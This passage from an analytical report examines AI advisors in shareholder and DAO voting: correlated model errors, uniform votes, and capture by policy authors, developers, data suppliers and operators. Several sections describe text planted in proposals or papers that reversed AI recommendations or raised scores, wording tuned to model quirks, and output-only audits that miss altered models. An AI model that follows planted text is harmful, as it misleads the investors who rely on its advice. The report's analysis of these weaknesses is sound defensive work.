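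Gorbett and colleagues found a larger fall in correlation, from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, in 15 openly available models. They measured each model's judgment from its internal activity rather than its written answer. Even so, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the activity. This can happen because, in the formula, joint errors depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. For two advisors that are each wrong on 10 percent of votes, the same fall in correlation cuts joint errors from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Cutting each advisor's error rate to 7 percent instead, with no change in correlation, cuts joint errors to 2.8 percent. A fund choosing a second model would often do better to pick a more accurate one than one from a different family.

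*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher estimate, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the result, and the result is the same for every model. Even two forecasters who picked random numbers near 50 percent would have strongly correlated errors, since each error would depend mostly on whether the event happened.

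Many organizations already have one AI agent check another, but correlated errors weaken this safeguard. In the example with 10 percent error rates, a second advisor with unrelated errors would disagree with nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, it would disagree with about six, and the other four would look like confirmed recommendations. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns of this problem and suggests treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. It appears to rely on Kim and colleagues' study for the size of the problem, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't provide a second measurement.

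### Why comparing pairs isn't enough

Suppose three advisors are each wrong on 20 of 100 contested votes, and any two of them are wrong together on 8. Those facts fit at least two very different situations:

| Votes on which | All are right | One is wrong | Two are wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes fall on the same hard votes | 56 | 36 | 0 | 8 |
| Each pair has its own weak spot | 64 | 12 | 24 | 0 |

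If a third of the voters follow each advisor and nobody else votes, the majority is wrong 8 times in the top row and 24 times in the bottom row, even though every pairwise correlation is the same in both. In the bottom row, voters would be wrong less often if they all followed one advisor.

Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once. In Chen's larger test, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but it suggests that adding another model wouldn't have helped on some questions.

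### Whether the advice changes with the client

An advisor that adapted fully to each user would do less to make decisions alike, even if everyone used it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested for this adaptation in investment advice, where the law requires a recommendation to suit the client. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in traits such as age, income, savings and risk tolerance, and asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each client from 20 products. They then worked out which facts about a client best predicted the portfolio.

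The models' output depended mostly on the client's stated appetite for risk, which carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight in most of them. Income hardly mattered. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that the model receives a full profile but its output depends mainly on one or two salient facts. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four models, used the profile more evenly than the older GPT-4o.

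Web search also made clients' portfolios overlap more. Two typical GPT-5.4 clients had about 53 percent of their money in the same products without search and about 60 percent with it. The overlap also rose for the two smaller GPT-5.4 models, but not for GPT-4o. Ross and Lo suggest that search anchors the newer models to a common set of current products.

Risk tolerance should matter a great deal in a portfolio, so some concentration on it is reasonable. A voting advisor would do the equivalent if it collected ten facts about a shareholder but based her votes only on her concern about the climate, voting the same way for everyone who shares it. It might still give her a personal explanation for that standard vote. Nobody has yet run this test on ballots.

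### Language models voting for varied people

An early study, *LLM Voting* (2024), had models choose public projects on behalf of different personas and found that the models' votes were less diverse than people's. Later results are more favorable, but they depend heavily on what the model has to predict.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the profiles of nearly 11,000 real survey respondents from three US presidential elections. The models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly, but for some demographic groups the predicted vote share was off by 10 points or more. This can happen when the mistakes favor one candidate. In a group of 1,000 people, 85 percent accuracy leaves 150 mistakes. If 125 of them favor one candidate and 25 favor the other, the predicted vote share is off by 10 points,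 whereas an even split would leave it exactly right.

Including more information in the profile sometimes made the errors worse. Leaving out education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64 percent, which suggests that the model had been stereotyping. But leaving out race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40 percent. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer didn't help, because it made the same mistake each time. Telling it to be fair could double a group's error.

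*Generative AI voting* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It simulated over 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI choices were more consistent on simple majority ballots than on complicated ones that ask for preferences among many options. Most shareholder proposals are simple in that sense, but an AI can still be wrong about a whole group of voters on a simple ballot.

Instructing a model to use good judgment can also reduce variety in its votes. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and smaller versions of each to vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans on policies that divide experts. In one condition the model predicted how the person would vote, and in the other it estimated what would be best for them, with most of the weight on the long term. GPT-4o's votes matched its own default opinion 63 percent of the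 time in the first condition and 83 percent in the second, while Claude Sonnet's rose from 57 to 72 percent. Across the models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent, although the voters were the same.

On questions where experts agree, the same instruction moved votes towards the experts' view, which may be an improvement. But contested shareholder votes are often more like the divisive policies. A fund must act in its clients' best interest, so its AI system would probably get the kind of instruction that made votes more alike. Capponi and colleagues gave their DAO agent a similar instruction, to maximize long-term growth.

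### Policies, prompts and managers who leave

The four chatbots in the Kekst CNC test had no voting policy to apply. Ervine (2026), in *Proxy Voting*, therefore thinks the results best indicate what an individual shareholder would get. Ervine also quotes the founder of Pennant AI, who called the 45 percent figure "the wrong scoreboard." On this view, a system should be judged by whether it can follow each investor's policy, and one set up for a long-term index investor might vote differently from one set up for a hedge fund that trades on corporate events.

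The founder has an obvious interest in that argument, but Lee and Souther's experiment partly supports it, since ISS's guidelines changed Llama's votes but didn't make it vote like ISS.

Institutional voting has meanwhile become more varied. *Diligent sees record US director support amid rifts* (Sugue, 2026) reports that agreement with ISS's and Glass Lewis's benchmark recommendations fell among more than 60 investors in the 2025/26 season. Diligent, a governance data company, attributes this partly to pass-through voting and to large managers splitting their voting teams. BlackRock's two teams now differ in how often they support directors. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) also describes a "fracturing of shareholder voting blocs" as proxy advisors lose influence.

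So far, this is evidence against the fear that AI will make everyone vote alike. But two managers who leave ISS for systems built on the same model may agree with each other as often as they did before. To detect that, Diligent would have to compare the managers' contested votes directly.

### From exam questions to ballots

The correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between rival models come from exam questions and factual claims, and they could be higher or lower for mergers or board elections. Chen found that all the models failed on 12.7 percent of a set of science questions when they had to write their own answers, but shared failures were much less visible when the same questions were multiple choice. If the format of a question matters that much, a change from exams to ballots could matter more. Errors in proxy contests might be more varied, because the evidence is mixed and reasonable people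 disagree, or more similar, because the models quote ISS and draw on the same press releases.

DAO votes lack even a partial comparison of rival models like Kekst CNC's, because Capponi and colleagues tested only one model. For shareholder votes, the data needed to measure agreement among chatbots may already exist. Testing four models on three days across 49 contests makes 588 recommendations. Publishing them contest by contest would let anyone calculate how often the chatbots agreed with one another and how often each sided with ISS.

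## Who can steer a widely used AI advisor

A party that wants to win a vote can persuade the voters or change the advice they follow. Changing the advice becomes more worthwhile as more voters use the same advisor.

### What one advisor is worth

A hypothetical company has 100,000 shareholders with equal stakes. Three AI advisors each guide 20,000 of them, or 60 percent in total, and the other 40,000 decide for themselves. Two of the advisors and 15,000 of the independent shareholders oppose a proposal, so it is about to lose by 55,000 votes to 45,000.

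The sponsor needs 5,001 opponents to switch. If contacting an independent opponent costs $20 and persuades two in five, the sponsor has to contact about 12,500 of the 15,000, for $250,000. Or it could spend $50,000 trying to sway one of the opposed advisors, with an even chance of success. That averages $100,000 per success, and each success moves 20,000 votes. At these invented prices, a vote costs $50 through persuading opponents individually and $5 through the advisor. The method that sways the advisor may also work at the next company, where the sponsor would otherwise have to contact a new set of shareholders.

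If the same 60,000 followers were split among thirty advisors with 2,000 each, the sponsor would have to sway three advisors. At $100,000 each, that would cost $300,000, so the sponsor would do better to talk to shareholders. But if all thirty advisors ran on one model and the same approach worked on every copy, the cost would fall back to $100,000. The difficulty of swaying a market with many advisors therefore depends on how many different systems they run on.

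### When the prize is a treasury

In a DAO, the winner of a vote can sometimes collect money directly. In July 2024, members of Compound approved Proposal 289 by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). The proposal allocated 499,000 COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, to an investment product designed by the Golden Boys, a group led by a large holder known as Humpy. An earlier version had failed. Other members accused the group of buying tokens on the open market to force the proposal through over a weekend.

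About 35 addresses voted for the Compound proposal and 22 voted against it, according to blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations* (2024). COMP has a total supply of 10 million tokens, so holders of roughly 7 percent of the supply won the vote, and only 13 percent of the supply was voted at all.

People disagree about whether this was an attack. Humpy said the arrangement didn't let anyone steal or divert the funds. The delegate Wintermute had already objected that only the Golden Boys' signatories could withdraw the money, so the DAO couldn't recall it. Two days after the vote, Humpy agreed to drop the proposal in exchange for a plan to share 30 percent of Compound's market reserves with holders who lock up their tokens (blocmates' *Compound ‘Governance Attack’ Whale Agrees to Revoke Proposal* (2024)).

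AI advice played no known part in the vote, but the margin was narrow. The proposal would have failed if 24,278 votes, under 2 percent of those cast, had switched sides. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $1.2 million. An AI advisor whose users held that many tokens could have decided the vote on a $24 million proposal, and someone able to sway the advisor wouldn't have had to buy any tokens.

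Humpy had also fought Balancer, another protocol, for months in 2022, at times using several wallets to control more than half of the vote. Both cases involve the same person, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

### Five points of influence

| Party | What it could gain | What it would change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the voting policy | Fees from companies that buy its other services | A rule, or an instruction to the model | Any reader if the policy is public, otherwise only insiders |
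| Model developer | Votes that suit itself, its customers or its industry | Training or built-in instructions | Users who rerun old ballots after an update |
| Data supplier | Fees from the companies it covers | A figure, a scoring formula or the choice of sources | Anyone who checks a figure against company filings; a new formula is harder to spot |
| Operator who can override | Business from the company holding the vote | One vote, after the AI system has made its recommendation | Few outsiders, because funds publish their votes but not the advice they overrode |
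| Proposal's author | A win, or in a DAO the money itself | The text that the AI system reads | Every reader, unless the text is invisible to people |

### The author of the policy

An investor who replaces ISS with an AI system still has to tell the system what to value. Hall, who had earlier studied DAO delegates, tried this in early 2026 and described the results in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. An advisor built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and given ISS-style principles matched ISS on over 90 percent of 35 shareholder proposals. Small changes in the instructions, such as more emphasis on long-term shareholder value, noticeably changed that rate. Hall concluded that some of the ideology people object to in ISS would move into the instructions.

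The demonstration was small, and a score of 32 out of 35 is consistent with a true rate between about 77 and 98 percent. Hall also seems to have adjusted the instructions on the same proposals used to test them, which inflates the score. Llama matched ISS on only 75 percent of a much larger set. But the sensitivity to wording matters even if the exact rate is wrong, because ISS publishes its policy every year, while a firm can keep its instructions to a model private.

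ISS is also the best-documented case of a policy author with a conflict of interest, since it sells consulting to the companies whose shareholder votes it advises on. A company might buy the consulting because it is useful, or because it hopes for more favorable recommendations. ISS says a firewall separates the two businesses. ECGI's *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor?* points out that outsiders can barely check this, because a lack of disclosure keeps them from knowing which companies are consulting clients.

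Li (2016), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, did not have the names of ISS's corporate clients and used large companies as a stand-in. Li compared ISS's recommendations before and after Glass Lewis, a competitor that sold no consulting at the time, began covering each company. If ISS had been going easy on its clients, a second opinion from a firm without such clients would make that harder to hide, and ISS should toughen its recommendations more for clients than for other companies.

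ISS became tougher on management. ProMarket reports that ISS's support for shareholder proposals, which management usually opposes, rose by 11.9 percentage points at large companies relative to the comparison group. Its opposition to management's pay plans rose by 4.3 points, from a base of 19 percent, and its opposition to proposals on issuing shares and similar matters rose by 2.9 points, from a base of 12 percent. Li found no effect on ordinary director elections, where ISS's rules left less room for judgment, but did find one for first-time nominees and directors of underperforming companies.

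Li argues that better pay plans, which companies may get by paying for good advice, wouldn't explain why ISS's support fell once a competitor was watching. Among proposals with possibly biased recommendations, Li also compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Companies where the proposals passed later performed slightly worse and paid their executives more than expected, which would be surprising if the plans were better.

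The weaker part of the evidence is its use of large companies as a stand-in for ISS's consulting clients. Large companies attract more press and more activists, so a second advisor might change ISS's behavior toward them for reasons unrelated to consulting. Li had obtained ISS's actual client list, which ISS shows to institutional clients who want to check for conflicts, but wasn't allowed to use it for research. Published results based on that list would settle much of the argument.

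Lee and Souther found that ISS departed from Llama more often at companies with governance consultants, which also suggests favoritism, though the consultants may have had nothing to do with ISS. *Are Corporate Governance Ratings Biased?* found no such favoritism in the governance scores that ISS gave companies from 2013 to 2021, even around changes in ISS's ownership. It suggests that the scores left analysts little discretion and that outsiders could verify them. These findings and Li's result for routine director elections together suggest that the conflict of interest does the most damage where the rules are vague. An AI advisor told to decide "case by case" would be open to the same favoritism, whereas one with a published rule on attendance would leave its owner little room to favor anyone.

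Competition may also restrain ISS less than it did in Li's data, because Glass Lewis has since begun to sell consulting too, as Lee and Souther note. Three AI advisors that all sold services to companies would have a similar reason to avoid embarrassing one another.

Governments can also put pressure on a policy's author. In August 2026, partly because ISS now sells corporate consulting, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it didn't intend to challenge ISS's business. The withdrawal isn't a finding that ISS broke the law. Five states have also sued ISS for allegedly putting sustainability ahead of returns, and no court has ruled on those allegations, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). Much of this scrutiny was already under way during the 2026 season, when ISS opposed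 8.3 percent of executive pay proposals, down from 9.2 percent in 2025. An analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance gives better share prices and greater caution under scrutiny as possible reasons. If caution explains even part of the drop, political pressure changed ISS's recommendations without anyone announcing a new rule.

### The model developer

A developer could affect the advice of every firm that builds on its model without changing any firm's policy. Alphabet, for example, develops Gemini and holds its own shareholder votes, some of them on how it uses AI. No developer is known to have slanted votes this way.

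A slant could also arise by accident. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) simulated company boards of AI agents and gave them proposals to hand decisions over to AI. When a proposal was flawed, boards that trusted AI rated it more workable and less risky than skeptical boards did. Neutral boards were generally closer to the trusting ones. A shareholder who doesn't tell an advisor their views on AI might therefore get advice that favors relying on it, which would benefit the industry that built the advisor. Because the boards were simulated, the study doesn't show that this slant exists in advice on real ballots, but it does give a reason to test for it.

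The closest human precedent is the owner of a proxy advisor. When ProMarket described Li's study, two Canadian pension investors owned Glass Lewis, and a private equity firm owned ISS. An owner with other investments may care how other people vote. An owner has to influence analysts, who may object or talk to the press, while a developer could alter a model through a routine update. Users who kept their old ballots could run them through the updated model to see what changed, although they might mistake a slant for an improvement.

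### The data supplier

A data supplier can influence an advisor without having access to it. If an investor's policy is to vote against directors at companies with poor environmental scores, whoever calculates the scores can decide how the investor votes. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities paid for the ratings investors relied on, and the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

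Glass Lewis's merger with Clarity AI puts the data and the voting advice in one firm. That could reduce errors, since the people who write the policy can question the people who collect the figures. But the merger also removes an outside check, because an advisor has less reason to doubt a score its own firm sells. Europe has some protection because, as Dina reports, a law that has applied since July 2026 requires authorization for firms that sell environmental, social and governance ratings in the European Union.

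In *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*, James Langston and Carmen Lu, partners at the law firm Paul, Weiss, expect companies to notice how much the inputs matter. They suggest that the two sides in a proxy contest may put less effort into arguing for an outcome and more into convincing investors which data, weights and assumptions to use. This lobbying happens before there is a vote to attract attention.

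Anyone who publishes can become a source for a public chatbot, because its sources aren't fixed. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes earlier research in which hostile parties influenced chatbots on topics with few reliable sources. That research concerned politics, but the same may be possible for a small company or a new DAO, which may have hardly any independent coverage. When a chatbot cites an automated reprint of a press release, as Estin and colleagues often saw, a company's own claim can reach an investor as if an outside publication had made it.

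### The operator who can override

An asset manager that uses an AI advisor can usually change a vote before casting it. The manager needs this power to correct mistakes, but could also use it to favor a company it does business with. ProMarket notes that some institutional investors manage, or hope to manage, the retirement plans of companies whose shares they vote. The executives who choose the plan's manager also have their own pay put to a shareholder vote.

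A manager that charges 0.04 percent earns $400,000 a year from a $1 billion retirement plan, but in the earlier example, the same manager could expect to gain only about $4 a year from studying a vote on a $1 billion stake.

An operator could act on this incentive without leaving much trace. If a manager overrode its AI system on 20 votes out of 100,000, it could truthfully say that it had followed the system 99.98 percent of the time, even if all 20 overrides were at companies whose retirement plans it ran. The overall rate would reassure clients without showing where the overrides occurred. To find the pattern, clients would need a list of the overrides, the system's original recommendations and the manager's business relationships.

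Human managers have always been able to do this, but an AI system gives them a new excuse. A manager that sides with a company's executives can say it followed a neutral machine's advice when that advice favors them, and that a person exercised judgment when it doesn't.

### The proposal's author

People who write proposals already have an advantage over those who vote on them. At companies, management wins close votes more often than chance would predict, according to research that Balietti and colleagues cite. They describe a DAO proposer as someone who sets the agenda like management, signals a preferred choice like a proxy advisor, and votes tokens like a large shareholder. When voters use an AI advisor, the proposer gains a fourth source of influence by writing much of what the advisor reads.

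Hall tested how far this could go by adding text to proposals, and the added text sometimes reversed the advisor's recommendation. The advisor bound to ISS-style principles was much harder to sway than one without them, but it also changed its answer on one disputed proposal. A personal advisor built on Claude Opus 4.5 first recommended what Hall would have chosen, but it also reversed its recommendation. The experiment shows that reversals can happen but gives little idea of how often, because Hall didn't report a rate across many proposals.

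Later tests cover newer models, though none uses shareholder ballots. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, review 898 scientific papers with and without text planted to raise their ratings. The planted text often raised weak papers' scores enough for acceptance, but its effect varied sharply between model families. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026), changing a document's filename alone shifted some AI assessors' judgments of the writing. An advisor's resistance to manipulation therefore seems to depend heavily on which model it uses, and a newer release date doesn't establish that it is safe.

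Planting text that only a machine will read is deceptive, and ICLR, a major AI conference, has treated it as research misconduct since 2026. Most writing for AI readers isn't deceptive. For example, a company might put its directors' attendance in a clear table so that software can find it. The table makes the information easier for people to find too, and an advisor that reads it correctly gives better advice.

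Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) tells boards that machines as well as people now interpret their governance. Estin and colleagues advise both companies and activists to treat each chatbot as a separate proxy advisor and tailor material to it. They found that chatbots almost never cited the long slide presentations that both sides prepare for ISS and Glass Lewis, and they ask whether more press releases would help to "flood the zone." Langston and Lu are more hopeful about the effect on argument, since they expect better analysis to expose weak points added for bulk. Both could be right, because Langston and Lu are predicting how large investors' own systems will behave, while Estin and colleagues observed public chatbots.

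Someone drafting a proposal can try hundreds of accurate, visible wordings on a model and submit whichever one it supports. This practice falls between clear disclosure and deception, and is harder to classify than either. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gain may be large. It tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a scenario in which a group had to vote. Models chose a particular option in 4.3 percent of responses to one version and 68.8 percent of responses to the other. Producing this gap required no false statements, but the gap could be much smaller for a normal ballot because the scenario pitted personal risk against the group's interest.

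A proposal author with access to the same model as the voters can test wordings on the advisor itself. Campaigners also test slogans on people, which is not usually called capture, but a focus group predicts voters' reactions only roughly. A reasonable test for acceptable wording is whether it would still help if the voters knew how the author had chosen it. A plain attendance table would pass this test, while a phrase that works only because of a quirk in the model would fail.

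### Whether software is easier to check

The best reply to these worries is that software can be tested in ways people can't. An auditor could take 1,000 old ballots from an advisor's corporate clients, replace the companies' names with those of non-clients, and run them again. If 40 recommendations change, and only 5 change when the auditor reruns the ballots unaltered, the names are probably affecting the advice. This test wouldn't work on an ISS analyst, who would remember the companies. Lee and Souther's system always gave the same answer to the same prompt, which would make the comparison easier.

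The test is informative only if the auditor examines the system that voters use. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) compared two ways of detecting altered AI systems. Checks based only on a system's outputs missed between 88.6 and 94.1 percent of the altered versions on average, and the most capable evaluator missed the most. Checking whether the deployed system was the declared one missed none. This second kind of check would catch a secretly replaced model, but it can't show whether the declared model was fair, so an auditor needs both kinds.

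Auditors also need a form of access that doesn't let the firm prepare for the test. In August 2026, evaluators tested Gemini without seeing its weights, using questions that Google couldn't see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the audit as a working design but notes that it still required some trust in Google. A proxy advisor could use a similar design to keep its clients' policies confidential.

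Logs need to record what went into a decision as well as the reasons the model gave. *Proxy Advisors Under Artificial Intelligence* (Iwasaki, 2025) raises the problem of voting recommendations that rest on unverified reasoning. The logs would have to include the documents, instructions, model version, first recommendation and any override, so that someone else could rerun the decision.

Anyone, including an attacker, can query a public chatbot thousands of times to find its weak points. An in-house system such as Proxy IQ is harder for outsiders to probe, which also makes it harder for them to audit.

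Even good logs are useful only to people who have access to them, and firms may have to keep them private to protect their clients. In September 2026, ISS asked a federal court to block an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on how its clients had voted, calling the demand unconstitutional (ISS STOXX, *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information*, 2026). An AI advisor's logs would reveal more, because they would also contain each client's instructions.

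## Safeguards and rules that limit dependence on one advisor

An audit can show that an advisor is biased, but it may not reduce the number of votes that depend on that advisor. Other measures reduce that number or limit the damage when the advisor is wrong. Few of them work equally well against both homogenization and capture.

| Measure | Effect on homogenization | Effect on capture | Main cost |
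|---|---|---|---|
| Two advisors, with a person settling disagreements | Lower where the advisors disagree | Lower if they run on different models | Reviewers' time |
| Rewording tests | None, or slightly higher | Lower for authors who tune their wording | Extra computing |
| Published policies and vote logs | Little | Lower, because outsiders can find favoritism | Lost confidentiality |
| Expiring delegations | Lower if holders choose afresh | Shorter-lived | Missed quorums |
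| Caps on delegated votes | Lower unless several delegates share a model | Lower on the same condition | Some holders lose their first choice |
| Splitting a fund's votes | Lower | Lower | Less influence for a fund that does it alone |
| Investor assemblies | Lower if each fund has its own | Uncertain | Participants' time |

### Second opinions and human review

A fund with 1,000 contested yes-or-no votes might use two AI advisors, each wrong on 10 percent of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on about 42 votes, and they disagree on about 115. If the fund's staff review only the disagreements and get four out of five right, they make about 23 mistakes. Including the 42 shared errors, which the staff don't review, the fund makes about 65 mistakes, compared with 100 if it had used one advisor. At two hours a vote, the review takes about 230 hours, while reading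 all 1,000 proposals would take 2,000.

If the advisors' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 180 votes and the fund would make only about 46 mistakes. A better-chosen second advisor therefore creates more work for staff. A manager who wants to save staff time may prefer a second advisor that rarely disagrees with the first, even though that advisor is the least likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

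A sponsor who captures only one of the two advisors triggers a human review instead of winning the fund's vote. To avoid the review, the sponsor would have to capture both advisors or find a weakness in a model that both use.

Using two advisors does less to keep funds from voting alike. If fifty funds use the same two advisors, all fifty share the 42 unnoticed mistakes. But different people at each fund settle the 115 disagreements, so those votes reflect some independent judgment.

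Each advisor should answer before seeing the other's answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that AI agents in teams tended to average expert and non-expert views instead of giving the expert more weight. Larger teams did this more, and it was associated with worse results, though it also made the teams more robust to adversarial agents. Advisors that compromise would also hide disagreement that should trigger a review.

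### Rewording tests and deliberate variation

Added text reversed some of the recommendations in Hall's experiment, so a fund might want to test for the same weakness before it votes. It can reword a proposal several ways without changing its meaning, run the advisor on each version, and have a person review the vote if the answer changes. If 20 percent of possible rewordings would change the answer, testing ten random ones has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If only 5 percent would, the chance is 40 percent.

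The test works best against an author who tried hundreds of wordings to find one that the model happens to support. Nearly any rewording would undo that work, so a single rewording would probably be enough to expose it. Ten extra runs for each of the 100,672 proposals JPMorgan voted on in 2025 would total about a million runs, or about $10,000 at a hypothetical cent per run. The fund should have a different model write the rewordings, because the advisor's own model might keep the phrase that changes its recommendation.

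A rewording test can't detect an error that a model makes with every wording of a proposal. The test may also make the advisor's users vote more alike, because if everyone gets the answer that most rewordings produce, the accidental variation that used to split some of their votes disappears.

An operator could instead add variation on purpose. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on the same model could complete all eight jobs only if at least six chose option A and at least two chose option B. In one comparison, giving each agent its own random number hardly changed the total for A (158 of 216 choices, compared with 160 without the numbers). But the choices were better mixed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job.

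A voting advisor could use random numbers in a similar way. Say that 30 percent of a company's votes follow an advisor that estimates a 70 percent chance that a merger is good. If all its followers vote for the merger, they give it a lead of 30 percentage points. If each follower votes for it with 70 percent probability, about 21 percent of the company's votes go for it and 9 percent against, so the lead is only about 12 points.

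This weakens the bloc without adding any information, and almost a third of the followers vote against the advisor's best estimate. A fund manager with a duty to vote in clients' interests would struggle to justify that. Splitting the vote is easier to justify when clients want different things, because the manager can then divide it according to their wishes.

### Public records and expiry dates

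Outsiders can use an advisor's published policy to check whether it followed its own rules, and its published log to look for signs that it favored certain companies, but neither disclosure prevents the advisor's users from voting alike.

Knowing how many others follow an advisor might help shareholders decide whether to trust their own judgment. In the earlier example, a shareholder had good reason to trust hers, but only because she knew that 20 of the other 100 followed the advisor. Advisors could publish the share of each company's votes that they expect to guide, without naming clients.

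Publishing the recommendations themselves before the vote could let companies correct factual errors in time, but it is riskier because voters who aren't clients could copy the advice. One compromise is to publish the facts behind the recommendations before the vote and the recommendations afterwards.

Expiry dates on delegations, such as MakerDAO's, limit how long a captured delegate can keep using votes delegated by holders who have stopped paying attention, but they also reduce turnout. The DAO in the earlier example needs votes from 20 percent of its tokens and gets 12 percent from holders who vote for themselves. If delegates add 10 percent, a proposal reaches quorum with 2 points to spare. If a quarter of the delegated votes expire and nobody renews them, turnout falls to 19.5 percent and every proposal fails for lack of a quorum.

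A delegation to an AI also needs to expire after certain events. For example, it could end, with a few weeks' notice, whenever the operator changes the underlying model. If updates were frequent, holders would tire of renewing, so a DAO might let the delegate keep its votes if the new model gives nearly the same answers as the old one on past contested proposals.

### Caps on delegated votes

In a liquid democracy, people can cast their own votes or delegate them to someone else, who may delegate them further. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) asked whether delegation can reliably improve on direct voting when a question has a right answer. They assumed that voters delegate only to people better informed than they are, which favors delegation.

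Even so, they proved that no local method of delegating can guarantee that delegation will sometimes help and never do appreciable harm in a large group. A method is local if each voter's choice depends only on the voter and the people they know. Such a method can fail when everyone knows the same expert. Each voter sensibly delegates to that person without noticing how many others have done the same, and the group becomes only as accurate as the expert.

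Kahng and colleagues also designed a method that meets both conditions under mild assumptions. It uses information about the whole group and limits how many votes any one person can gather. This supports having a DAO's voting contract enforce a cap, since individual holders can't see the whole pattern of delegation or have little reason to look at it.

The right cap on followers depends on how accurate the other voters are. In the earlier example of 101 voters, ten followers reduced the group's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while 20 reduced it by 11. A cap of ten therefore seems reasonable in that group. But if two delegates run the same model and each has ten followers, accuracy falls by 11 points even though neither delegate exceeds the cap. So delegates that share a model have to be counted as one, which requires knowing which model each delegate uses.

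A cap also leaves some holders without their preferred delegate. In *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), Gölz, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proposed letting voters name several acceptable delegates and then choosing among them so that the largest delegate has as few votes as possible. For example, 90 holders with one vote each might give these answers:

| Holders | First choice | Second choice |
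|---|---|---|
| 60 | Alice | Bob |
| 20 | Bob | Chloe |
| 10 | Chloe | Alice |

If everyone gets their first choice, Alice has 60 votes, Bob has 20 and Chloe has 10. The system could instead send 30 of Alice's votes to Bob and Bob's original 20 to Chloe. Each delegate then has 30 votes, and every holder still has a delegate they find acceptable. Gölz and colleagues showed that, in a simple random model, the largest delegate's vote total grows far more slowly as voters join if each voter names two delegates instead of one.

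A second choice helps less if it is a close copy of the first. A holder who names two AI delegates built on the same model splits the votes between two addresses, but both delegates are prone to the same mistakes.

### Splitting a fund's votes

A fund that votes all its shares one way has much the same effect as a delegate whose voting power is uncapped. Suppose 100 shares will be voted on a proposal, 20 of them by one fund. The fund's AI representatives estimate that investors with 60 percent of its money support the proposal, while the other shareholders oppose it by 44 votes to 36. The proposal passes 56 to 44 if the fund votes all its shares in favor, but fails 52 to 48 if the fund splits them in line with the estimate.

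| How the fund votes | Total for | Total against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 shares with its majority | 56 | 44 | Passes |
| 12 for and 8 against | 48 | 52 | Fails |

If the other 80 votes match their owners' wishes, most of the company's owners, counted by money, oppose the proposal. Splitting the fund's votes defeats it. Casting them all in favor uses the shares of the fund's 40 percent minority to help pass a proposal those investors oppose.

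Splitting the fund's votes also limits the effect of a biased model. As in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, a five-point error moves only a few shares if the fund splits its votes, but can switch all of them if the fund votes with its majority. Under majority voting, someone who captures the fund's advisor therefore gains most on the questions that divide its investors.

A fund that splits its votes loses influence to funds that don't. If a fund casts 12 of its 20 shares for a proposal and 8 against, it gives the proposal a lead of four votes. A rival fund with similar investors that casts all 20 of its shares in favor gives the proposal a lead of 20, so its majority has five times the effect. Investors might reasonably object to splitting unless most large funds do it too.

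Fulay and colleagues warn that automated voters could converge, and compare the danger to the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading intensified a sudden fall in the stock market. Proportional voting limits the harm only when some of the estimates remain right, so it doesn't protect against one model misreading the proposal for every investor.

### Asking 150 investors

Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore have suggested investor assemblies, which don't need AI. A fund would randomly select about 150 of its investors to discuss the trade-offs between money and other values. They would hear from experts and then write guidelines for the manager to follow. Fulay and colleagues, who include Landemore, describe the idea as an adaptation of citizens' assemblies, which have discussed questions such as abortion and electoral reform.

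An assembly, unlike a menu of policies, gives its members time to learn about a question. It could also make votes less uniform across funds, because assemblies at different funds may write different guidelines. Each fund would still vote all its shares the same way, though, unless its guidelines provided for splitting them.

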